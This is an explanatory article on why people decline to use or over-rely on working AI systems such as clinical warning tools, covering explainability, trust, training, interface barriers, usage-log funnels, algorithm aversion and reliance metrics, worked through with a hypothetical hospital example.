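# Barriers to the adoption of AI by end users and decision makers: explainability, trust, training and interface design

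## Why a working AI system may go unused

Barriers to AI adoption are obstacles that keep people from using an AI system, or from using it well, after it has passed its technical tests. End users, such as nurses, air traffic controllers and intelligence analysts, work with the system's output. Decision makers act on that output or decide whether the system may enter service. Either group may leave a system unused because they find it opaque, untrustworthy, unfamiliar or awkward to work with.

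The problem is older than AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 account of paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is highly capable, but whether it will be used is still an open question. It works through a case in steps, requesting parts of the patient's history, ordering tests and revising its working diagnosis as results arrive. Microsoft published a study of the system in *Science* in October 2026 and titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex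 Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Those are wide margins, and the test was more lifelike than the multiple-choice exams that researchers used for earlier medical AI. In a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, dismissed those exams: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But the cases were simulated, and the physicians were competing against the tool, so none of them had to decide whether to open it, believe it, or drop their own diagnosis in its favour. Microsoft plans a further study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent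 evaluations. If the physicians do work independently, though, the study will still not show what a doctor does with the system's answer.

### Obtaining, permitting, consulting and relying

People who say that a hospital "uses" an AI system could mean several things. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, separates three choices. An organisation chooses whether to procure and deploy the system, a person chooses whether to consult it regularly in their work, and a person who has consulted it chooses whether to rely on a given output. "Adoption" refers to procuring and deploying a system or consulting it regularly. "Reliance" refers to how far the person lets the output settle the decision.

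Organisations and end users have different reasons for adopting or rejecting AI. Across ten papers on why organisations adopt AI, Yu and colleagues found that all ten discussed the quality or availability of data, five discussed governance and regulation, and four discussed cost or time savings. A doctor on a ward may care more about whether any colleague vouches for the model. A system can therefore meet all of a procurement team's criteria and still go unused by staff. Much of the experimental research reveals little about people who would never have opened the tool, because studies of reliance typically give participants a tool and measure how often they defer to it.

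Operational use of an AI system also requires an authoriser, a decision maker who accepts the system's risk and permits it to enter service. Without that permission, a system that a hospital has bought and put on trial is not in operational use. The same applies when a nurse pastes a patient's observations into a public chatbot and follows the advice. The nurse is consulting AI and relying on it, but nobody has accepted the risk on the hospital's behalf or planned how staff will do the task when the system fails or the hospital withdraws it.

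The form of this permission varies by field. The closest general equivalent in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) is conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether a product meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market. This tells the authoriser only part of what they need to know. A hospital's medical director, for example, still has to judge whether a product that is fit for sale is safe on that hospital's wards, with the number of nurses it has at night.

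### Four barriers

The example here is an imagined hospital warning system that performs well on past patients' records. It reads each inpatient's vital signs and blood results, estimates the risk of serious deterioration in the next twelve hours, and alerts the ward nurse when the estimate passes a threshold. The nurse decides whether to call a doctor, the doctor decides whether to move the patient to intensive care, and the medical director is the authoriser.

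The explainability barrier is a lack of usable information about why the system produced an output. For example, a nurse may see an alert that reads only "high risk" for a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch. The nurse cannot tell whether the software has picked up a slow fall in blood pressure or a mistyped blood result, and so does not know what to check or what to tell the doctor. Several of the people whom Yu and colleagues interviewed complained that missing explanations make a model's mistakes harder to identify.

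The trust barrier is a person's unwillingness to depend on a system, whether or not the system is trustworthy. It can prevent use even when the person understands the system's reasons. For example, a nurse may understand an alert that lists a patient's falling blood pressure, but assume the warning tool is useless because the last one on the ward was.

A training barrier exists when people lack the knowledge or practice to work with the output. Our nurse now believes the alert, but nobody has explained whether a score of 30 means a 30% chance of deterioration or is a point on some other scale. The nurse also hasn't been told whether an alert alone is reason enough to call the intensive care team at night, and so waits for clearer signs.

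The interface is a barrier when a system's output reaches people in a way that doesn't fit their work. For example, a hospital's nurses may be trained to use a system, trust it, and be able to see the reasons for its output with one click. They may still not use it if it is on a desktop computer at the nurses' station, behind a separate log-in, while they are at a bedside at the other end of the ward.

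In each version, one barrier was enough to keep the system from being used, and spending money on another would not have helped. More detailed explanations do not help a nurse who never sees the alert. The same barriers can stop the medical director, who may be unable to interpret the developer's test results or may reasonably doubt them.

Barriers also cause one another. The choice of alert threshold, for example, can lead staff to distrust a system. Suppose the ward system monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate, and that it catches 90% of those 20 but wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. It then raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one alert in six is correct. The developer can quote the 90% figure in good faith, but most alerts are still false because deterioration is rare. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley observed that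 false alarms are a common cause of its neglect. They wrote that this often happens because the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases is set without considering the base rate, which is how common the condition is.

The distrust may then spread beyond the system that caused it. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) considers an air traffic control system in which false conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are getting too close, are frequent and sound the same as other alarms, such as the one for low altitude. This might create a "cry wolf" effect, with controllers disregarding the system's alerts. Poor training could have a similar effect on the ward. A nurse who has not been told about the one-in-six figure will take the first five false alerts as proof that the system is broken. When staff report that they do not trust a system, their distrust may be the result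 of earlier problems that could be fixed by changing the alert threshold or the induction course.

### Use, disuse and over-reliance

Most later writers start from Parasuraman and Riley's vocabulary. They define "use" as human operators voluntarily switching automation on or off, so turning it off at the right moment also counts as use. "Disuse" is neglect or underuse of automation. "Misuse" is excessive reliance on it, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or can bias their decisions. Because "misuse" of AI now so often suggests crime, "over-reliance" is the clearer term for accepting the system's output when it is wrong. The fourth category, "abuse", occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks are not automated. This can promote both disuse and over-reliance.

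The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of over-reliance. According to Lee and See, the automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Nobody aboard was reluctant to use the technology, so a survey of the bridge would have found very high adoption.

Whether it is a mistake to reject an output depends on how good the output is compared with what the person would have done alone. Say the system is right in a share *r* of cases and the person, unaided, in a share *p*. Someone who always follows the system scores *r*, and someone who always ignores it scores *p*. Put in Microsoft's emergency department figures and assume, as nobody has yet shown, that they would hold in a hospital: *r* is 0.80, *p* is 0.47, and a doctor who ignores the system gives up 33 percentage points. A doctor who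 accepts its answer in half the cases, with no sense of which half, gets

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.635,

or 63.5%. A doctor who could tell the good answers from the bad might do better than 80%, since doctors presumably get some cases right that the system gets wrong. That ability is the point of calibrated trust, trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

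When *r* is lower than *p*, a person who cannot tell good outputs from bad does best to ignore the system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, drawing on earlier experiments with automated diagnostic aids, puts the threshold at a reliability of around 0.75. Below that, people may continue to depend on the aid even where they would perform better without it. The threshold is not the same for every AI system, because it depends on the difficulty of the task and the skill of the person, but users of other systems can also keep following advice that makes their work worse.

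*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alerts. A doctor who learned to discount it was exercising sound judgement, not "disuse" in the sense of rejecting a system that would have helped. Pushing uptake to 100% would have caused more interruptions and possibly some false reassurance about the patients the tool had missed. Uptake is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how often people accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones.

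### What assurance has to cover

Assurance means gathering, testing and communicating evidence that people can depend on a system for a stated use. The UK government's guidance divides AI assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating. For the ward system, measuring means collecting data on how the software performs, including in different settings. Evaluating means judging the risks and effects against agreed benchmarks, for instance whether one correct alert in six is tolerable on a busy night. Communicating means giving the findings to the medical director, the regulator and the nurses in a form that each can use. The goal is justified trust, which requires both a trustworthy system and good grounds for people to trust it.

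Technical tests are part of evaluating an AI system, but they measure only its output, and patients benefit only if someone acts on that output. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the software flags 18 of the 20 who will deteriorate, so the test report gives its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, as 90%. If nurses are tired of false alarms and act on only half the alerts, without being able to tell which are correct, about nine of the 20 get help because of the system. Its sensitivity on the ward is then in effect 45%, which retesting the software on stored records would not reveal.

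Testing the software without its users also misses other effects. A doctor may examine a patient less carefully after seeing a low score. Nurses may or may not notice when a faulty sensor sends the software wrong readings. After a year of alerts, the ward may have lost the habit of spotting deterioration unaided, and find this out when the system goes down. To detect these effects, an evaluator has to test the system with people doing something close to their real work, under something close to their usual workload. Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, along with the automation's reliability and consistency and how noticeable its status indicators are. A trial in a quiet room, with a single task and no telephone, will probably make the system look better than it would in real use.

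The UK government accepts that no single technique is enough and that low-risk uses need fewer techniques. For riskier uses, the authoriser may want an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions.

### Whether better models will remove the barriers

Improvements in AI alone may not remove the barriers to its adoption. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They treat that bottleneck as something to work on, and ask how testing could become faster and how regulators might change their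 processes. They also criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, and cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

Others expect capability to matter more. Kapoor and colleagues say many AI chief executives believe superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks and compress a century of progress into a few years, and that some of the industry's strongest critics share that premise. But they are summarising a position they oppose, in an essay that announces a new research organisation built around the rival view, so they argue for that view without testing it.

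Some of the people whom Yu and colleagues interviewed spoke more positively of chatbots, which allow back-and-forth discussion, than of tools that give a single recommendation. A more capable language model might therefore lower the explainability barrier without changing how a hospital ward runs. If a system acted entirely by itself, nurses would not have to consult it or rely on it at all. The medical director would still have to accept the risk, and would need stronger evidence to do so, because no nurse would be there to catch the system's errors.

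## Finding out what is stopping people from using the system

A team whose AI system is going unused needs to find the cause before it picks a remedy, or it may waste money on the wrong barrier. It should first check that the system performs well locally, then read the usage logs, watch people work, interview users and non-users, and finally run a survey. Each step helps the team decide whom to watch or what to ask in the next. The performance check comes first because staff are right to ignore a poor system, in which case the team may not need to investigate further.

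### Local performance

A developer's test results describe only the patients who were tested. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 studies of what health professionals want from AI tools. In one, interviewees pointed out that protocols differ between healthcare organisations, so each has to validate a system for itself. In another, doctors in rural Chinese clinics found many of a system's recommendations impractical because they lacked the equipment or the medicines. Those recommendations may have been medically correct, and an accuracy test alone would not have exposed the problem.

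To check the ward warning system, the hospital can run it on the records of its own recent patients and compare the scores with what happened to them and with what the nurses caught unaided. Records from before the system went live are best, because once staff act on alerts, some patients who would have deteriorated don't, and correct alerts can look false. Even a good result does not show whether anyone looks at the outputs.

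### Usage logs

Suppose the ward system should have helped with 1,000 cases over three months. Its output was available in 900 of them. Staff opened the output in 360 cases and followed it in 270. Overall use is therefore

0.90 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.27, or 27%.

| Step | Cases left | Share of previous step | Cases lost | Overall use if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output available | 900 | 90% | 100 | 30% |
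| Output opened | 360 | 40% | 540 | 67.5% |
| Output followed | 270 | 75% | 90 | 36% |

A better explanation on the output screen, which a team might add after hearing complaints about "black boxes", would reach only the people who open that screen. Even if it persuaded all of them, use would rise from 27% to just 36%. Most of the loss comes earlier, in the 540 cases where the output was available and nobody opened it. Doubling the opening rate to 80%, with nothing else changed, would raise use to 54%.

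The 54% figure depends on people following the extra outputs as often as they follow the current ones. That is doubtful, because the staff who open outputs now may be the keenest to use the system. The 36% limit applies to the explanation's direct effect; over some months, a few people might come back after hearing that the screen is better. The maximum is also a poor target, because some of the 90 outputs that staff opened and rejected were presumably wrong.

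The count of eligible cases has to come from outside the system, for example from admission records, because the software may have no entry for a patient whose blood results never reached it. Breaking the average down by person also helps. If 40% of the staff open every output and the rest open none, the team should find out how the two groups differ, which might be as simple as who has a log-in. If everybody opens about 40% of outputs, the team would do better to check whether use varies with the time of day or the type of patient.

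Logs can also mislead about what people did. A doctor who had already decided to call intensive care will appear to have followed the system's output. A nurse who opens an alert only to dismiss it will appear to have read it, which is a particular problem with alerts that users didn't request.

### Watching the work

The logs show where people stop using the system, but somebody has to visit the ward, including at night, to see why. An observer might find that logging in takes forty seconds, or that one nurse opens the scores at handover and reads them out to everyone else, in which case the logs undercount use. In the rural clinics that Liu and colleagues describe, doctors saw many patients a day with frequent interruptions, while the software suited a slow, standardised consultation. A doctor there might only say "I'm too busy", but an observer could see which screens were taking up the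 time.

Watching people use the software can also reveal faults that don't show up in their ratings. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, asked 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina to think aloud while using a mock-up of a tool that predicts viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. The staff rated its usability and ease of learning at 4.33 out of 5, but some struggled to tell when the data had been recorded because the timeline numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them.

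Observation has limits. People may work more carefully with a stranger beside them, and a rare emergency may not happen while the observer is there. It is also hard to tell by watching why someone isn't using the system. A nurse who never opens the output looks the same whether the reason is distrust, fear of blame or forgetting that the system exists.

### Interviews with users and non-users

Interviewers can use the logs to find people who open most outputs, people who used to and stopped, and people who never started. Questions about a recent case tend to work better than questions about attitudes. "What did you do when the alert came up for the patient in bed 12?" is less likely to get a stock answer than "Do you trust the system?"

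The Carnegie Mellon study by Yu and colleagues gives an idea of what interviews can bring out. They spoke to 16 people: six from medicine, four from journalism, four from public health and welfare, and two from law. Some were practitioners and others were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. The team sorted the answers into four factors that shape whether a decision maker chooses to consult AI:

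- the person's background, including professional experience and personal biases
- their perception of the AI, including its flaws and how far they can trust it
- the consequences for them, such as liability and a changed workload
- the implications they see for others, such as patients, clients and their employer.

The researchers turned these factors into an "AI adoption sheet", a page of questions to answer before building or introducing a tool. The questions include what flaws the decision maker thinks the model has, and what legal, professional or political liabilities they may face. Nobody has yet shown that filling in the sheet improves adoption, and the researchers leave that test to later work. The sheet is still a decent interview guide, because half of it covers things a developer would not find by inspecting the software.

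People in different professions faced different obstacles to using the same kind of tool. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff used AI to search and organise large sets of documents. Doctors seldom did, although reading patient histories is a large part of their work. One public-health participant said that a wrong spreadsheet formula from an AI tool is easy to catch because it doesn't work when you type it in. The medical participants were unsure what the tools added or whether they were safe, and they worried about malpractice. A hospital that buys one system for both its administrators and its doctors may therefore need to find out separately what is stopping each group from using it.

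Sixteen interviews can produce a list of reasons, but they can't show how common each one is, and two people can't represent the legal profession. All the participants were in the United States and had experience with AI in their field, so the interviews leave out people who had never used it. They ran from October 2023 to October 2024, and the models have improved greatly since. One participant had caught a chatbot using a racial stereotype, but had already repeated the test and found the problem gone.

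### Surveys of stated barriers

A survey can put numbers on the reasons that interviews have found, provided enough people answer. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. They report barriers only for the 22 who had used AI in clinical practice:

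| Barrier | Respondents | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient training | 12 of 22 | 55% | 35–73% |
| Lack of trust in recommendations | 12 of 22 | 55% | 35–73% |
| Workflow disruption | 7 of 22 | 32% | 16–53% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the three, and workflow disruption may be as common as lack of trust among clinicians like these. Estimating a figure of 55% to within ten points either way takes about 95 respondents, and estimating it to within five points takes about 380. The usual formula for this is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin². A single ward doesn't have that many nurses, so it would be better to survey all of them.

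The table also leaves out the 35 respondents who had never used AI clinically, whose answers matter most in a study of non-use. The team recruited partly through mailing lists and flyers, and could not calculate a response rate. Several team members also work on a trial of an AI alert.

The same team interviewed 11 clinicians, and their answers change how the survey percentages should be interpreted. Distrust often stemmed from the hospital's own records. One emergency physician said, "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs." Complaints about training were partly about earlier software that had arrived without explanation. Some clinicians were tired of the term "AI", and eight of the 11 preferred a mock alert that left it out, although the alerts also differed in other ways. The survey had no question about the term. A survey counts only the reasons its designers thought to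 list, so it makes sense to interview first, but the Emory team did both at the same time.

"Trust" also depended on the patient. Of the 57 respondents, 75% would trust AI for a stable ward patient and 44% for a critically ill one. But five interviewees whom the researchers took through a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for the routine early steps and more open to it for the harder decisions later. Five people are too few to prove much, but they may have been answering a different question, about where they could use help.

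In the HIV study, Wu and colleagues found that people hesitated more over clinical responsibility, workflow and the pace of technological change than over usability. Training was not a leading complaint either. One participant said of AI, "I think it's being rushed out too fast." The same person did not need a risk score, because the patient's viral load already showed the risk, and wanted something to act on instead. Prescribers more often raised authority and liability, while support staff talked about workflow and coordinating care. Participants saw a static mock-up with no model running behind it, so their answers do not reflect any experience of the system failing.

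These findings are compatible with Emory's, which group the barriers into training, trust, workflow and "other". A clinician who feared a lawsuit would presumably have been counted under "trust" or "other".

Surveys about imagined systems need particularly careful interpretation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, and average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Aerospace Testing International reported that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the scenarios. Because respondents had eight chances to object, that share could be high even if few people rejected any given scenario. If each person had an independent 13% chance of rejecting each scenario, about two-thirds would reject at least one, since 1 − 0.87⁸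 ≈ 0.67. Which scenarios people rejected would matter much more to an authoriser.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

A general dislike of taking advice from machines would be a simple explanation, and the best-known evidence for it is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies, people forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster (themselves or, in one study, another participant) would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some had seen the model's past forecasts alongside the true answers, some the human's, some both and some neither.

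The model outperformed the human forecasters in every study, and their average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Even so, in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. This was true even of people who had watched it beat the human, although in one of the four studies this difference was not statistically significant. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but they clearly lost confidence in the human, whose mistakes were larger, in only one study.

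Giving people some control can offset this. For a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers had 288 people forecast students' scores on a maths test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. That rose to 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People's changes often make a model's forecasts worse, but the groups that could make changes were more accurate overall because more of them used the model.

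Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, retested the idea with 280 people who predicted bicycle rentals, and again found that adjustable forecasts attracted more users. Showing people charts of how the model worked had a small effect that was not statistically significant. Only 180 participants were given the choice of using the model, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It is also unclear how far adjustable output would help on a hospital ward, where some decisions, such as whether to call intensive care, are yes or no and can't be adjusted slightly the way a forecast can.

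Other experiments point the opposite way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. They measured how far people moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

All participants got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight on advice, which is the fraction of the gap between their first guess and the advice that they closed, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the human advice. In another experiment, which reused the airline task, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves.

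Logg and colleagues reconcile the two sets of results by pointing out that their own participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's results also preferred it or were indifferent. Users may therefore start with some goodwill towards a new system and lose it when they see it make errors. If the logs show that staff opened most outputs in the first month and then stopped after a notorious false alarm, aversion is a good guess. If hardly anyone ever opened them, the cause is probably something else.

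Experts may treat advice differently than lay people do. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, who heavily discounted all advice, whether from a person or an algorithm. They were less accurate than lay people when the advice came from an algorithm. A senior doctor who ignores the ward system may also ignore colleagues, and improving the software's reputation would do little to change that.

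Reviews of the wider literature find that people dislike AI in some situations rather than in general. Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu explains that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach, and were averse to it if either condition failed. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that the resistance depends strongly on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The need for a personal approach matters in hospitals. One clinician told Yu and colleagues that the best clinicians "personalize their decisions around the patient", and a doctor who believes that may reject a tool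 even if they accept that it is accurate.

### What "lack of trust" can mean

Users may tell a manager "I don't trust it" because it is more polite than saying the system is useless, or safer than admitting they are afraid of being sued. A score on a trust questionnaire would not distinguish between these reasons and real distrust, but each should produce different evidence in the logs, observations and interviews.

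| Underlying reason | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Poor performance | Most of the outputs that staff reject turn out to be wrong |
| Explainability | Staff open the output, then search the record for what caused it |
| Trust | Use drops after a well-known error, though accuracy is unchanged |
| Training | Staff misread a sample output or don't know what to do next |
| Interface | The same people use it at one workstation and not at another |
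| Liability | Staff use it for low-stakes tasks but won't record that it influenced a clinical decision |
| Workload | The same people use it on quiet shifts and not on busy ones |
| Professional standing | Staff accept it as a check on their decision but not as a first opinion |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a nurse may skip the system on busy shifts because the interface is slow, in which case the interface is causing the workload problem.

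Interviews should include questions about liability, because a person can believe that a system is accurate and still have good reason to avoid it. Participants in the Carnegie Mellon study did not know whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer would be liable for an error. One asked, "All the clinicians have malpractice insurance. Do the algorithms?" and added that a doctor who is liable does not want to be told what to do. Some vendors offer to cover a law firm's losses from chatbot errors, but the lawyer remains responsible to the client. Lawyers also risk breaching client confidentiality by typing case details into a chatbot. One participant thought judges might avoid AI tools because a bad decision could hurt them in a later election campaign.

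Greater accuracy would make errors less likely, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for them. In an interview, it is useful to ask whether the person would use the system if the hospital confirmed in writing who is responsible. If they would, the next step is probably to involve the hospital's lawyers and insurers.

A complaint about accuracy can really be about workload. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that software which drafts a doctor's notes eased the paperwork but also gave doctors more to verify. A doctor who says "I can't trust the notes" may mean that checking them takes as long as writing them. Timing the whole task, including the checks, would show whether it does.

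People are probably least likely to admit that they worry about their professional standing. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that participants were more willing to bet on the model over another person than over themselves, and suggested that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. The comparison is between separate experiments, so it is only a hint. Some of the studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed describe clinicians' fears of being replaced or losing their skills. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA are more open about it, insisting in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) that AI must support pilots and not replace them. It would be unfair to attribute all of this to self-interest. An intensive care physician in the Emory study thought that bedside examination skills were already eroding from one generation of doctors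 to the next, and a hospital will need those skills when the system fails.

When two explanations remain plausible, the team can change one thing on one ward and see which step of the funnel changes. If the separate log-in is the problem, removing it should raise the opening rate above 40% and leave the share who follow the output at roughly 75%. If the opening rate stays at 40%, the log-in was not the main obstacle, and the hospital has learned this before changing every ward.

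## Measuring trust and reliance

Usage logs can show that staff followed the ward warning system's output in 270 cases, but not whether they should have followed it in those cases. To find out, the hospital has to measure trust and reliance separately, because people sometimes rely on a system they distrust or ignore one they trust.

Trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Drawing on social psychology, they argue that beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. A nurse who trusts the ward system may have no time to open it, and a doctor who trusts it may trust their own judgement more. The same doctor may follow advice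 they don't much believe when they are on a night shift with no senior colleague to ask.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches what a system can do. One of them, calibration, is the overall match. About one in six of the ward system's alerts is correct, so a nurse who expects most of them to be correct trusts the system too much, and a nurse who expects only one in fifty to be correct trusts it too little.

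Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. Suppose 15% of alerts are correct on the surgical ward and 60% on the kidney ward, and a doctor who covers both expects 35% on the surgical ward and 40% on the kidney ward. If the two wards produce equal numbers of alerts, the doctor's average expectation of 37.5% matches the true average, but the doctor will still take surgical alerts too seriously and kidney alerts not seriously enough.

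Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. A nurse whose trust has high functional specificity trusts alerts based on blood results but doubts those based on a finger sensor that keeps slipping off. If that trust also has high temporal specificity, the nurse starts doubting the sensor's alerts when it slips and stops when someone refits it.

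Calibrated trust requires all three. A hospital can roughly estimate how well its staff's trust is calibrated by asking them what share of alerts they expect to be correct, for each ward and type of alert, and comparing their answers with its records.

### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. On a widely used scale that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people give a rating from 1 to 7 to each of 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive" and "I can trust the system". The newer Trust in Automation questionnaire has separate subscales for how competent the system seems, how predictable it seems, and how ready the person is to trust automation in general.

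Questionnaires are cheap, and a hospital can repeat them to see whether attitudes are changing. But they record only people's impressions of a system, and people may think a bad system is excellent. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. People may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

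A trust score can also reflect the respondent more than the system. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications with an AI's help. Their general readiness to trust automation correlated with their trust in this AI at 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A hospital ward whose nurses tend to trust automation could therefore report higher trust than a ward with a better system.

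A trusting temperament does not reliably lead to over-reliance on automation. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers.

Satisfaction ratings have similar limits. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart clinicians three styles of explanation for one patient's risk score and interviewed them using a standard satisfaction scale. Many preferred a chart showing how much each factor had contributed to the score. The clinicians were not treating the patient, so their preference does not show that the chart would help them catch a wrong score.

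### Counting what people do

Behaviour is better evidence of reliance than opinion, but the most common measures of behaviour don't show whether people used the AI's advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of people's final decisions. High accuracy could mean that people weighed the advice well, or that they and the AI reached the same right answers independently.

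Eight experiments reported the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. That share includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. Eight reported the switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. The switching rate is a better measure of the AI's influence, but it doesn't distinguish switches that correct a mistake from those that introduce one.

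Override rates have the same flaw. If nurses override 2% of alerts, the system may be very good, or the nurses may have stopped reading the alerts. A hospital can easily monitor overrides after launch, but someone has to check a sample of cases to find out whether the nurses were right.

The time people spend checking an output is ambiguous too. An experienced doctor may need three seconds to see that an alert is sound, while anyone can spend a minute on a confusing screen.

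### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of reliance that account for whether the person or the AI was right. The person answers first, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The measures use only cases in which the first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

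relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose two doctors, A and B, each predict whether each of the same 200 patients will deteriorate overnight. Their first answers are identical. Doctor A has a relative AI reliance of 0.6 and a relative self-reliance of 0.8. Doctor B's scores are 0.8 and 0.4.

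| First answer | AI advice | Cases | A's final answer right | B's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | 21 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 168 | 169 |

Without the AI, each doctor would get 150 right. The AI alone gets 170, so both doctors do slightly worse than if they had accepted all its answers. A doctor who always knew which answer to believe would get 185.

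Doctor B accepts far more advice than Doctor A. In the 50 cases where the doctors first disagree with the AI, A switches to the AI's answer 24 times, a switching rate of 48%, and B switches 37 times, a rate of 74%. The agreement rate is 87% for A, with 26 overrides, and 93.5% for B, with 13. Yet B gets only one more patient right, because accepting more good advice gains seven right answers and accepting more bad advice loses six. A hospital that tracked only acceptance would mistake B's behaviour for a great improvement.

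Doctor A is better at telling good advice from bad. A person who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would average 0.7 on relative AI reliance and 0.3 on relative self-reliance, and the two averages would add up to 1 at any other rate of random switching too. A's scores add up to 1.4 and B's to 1.2. B still makes more correct decisions because the AI is right in 35 of the 50 disagreements, so deferring to it more often helps.

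That advantage would disappear if the AI got worse. Suppose a faulty update reversed the figures, so that the doctors were right in 35 of the disagreements and the AI in 15. If A and B kept the same reliance scores, A would get 172 patients right and B 161. An authoriser who expects the system's performance to vary may therefore prefer doctors like A, even though B got one more patient right in the original test.

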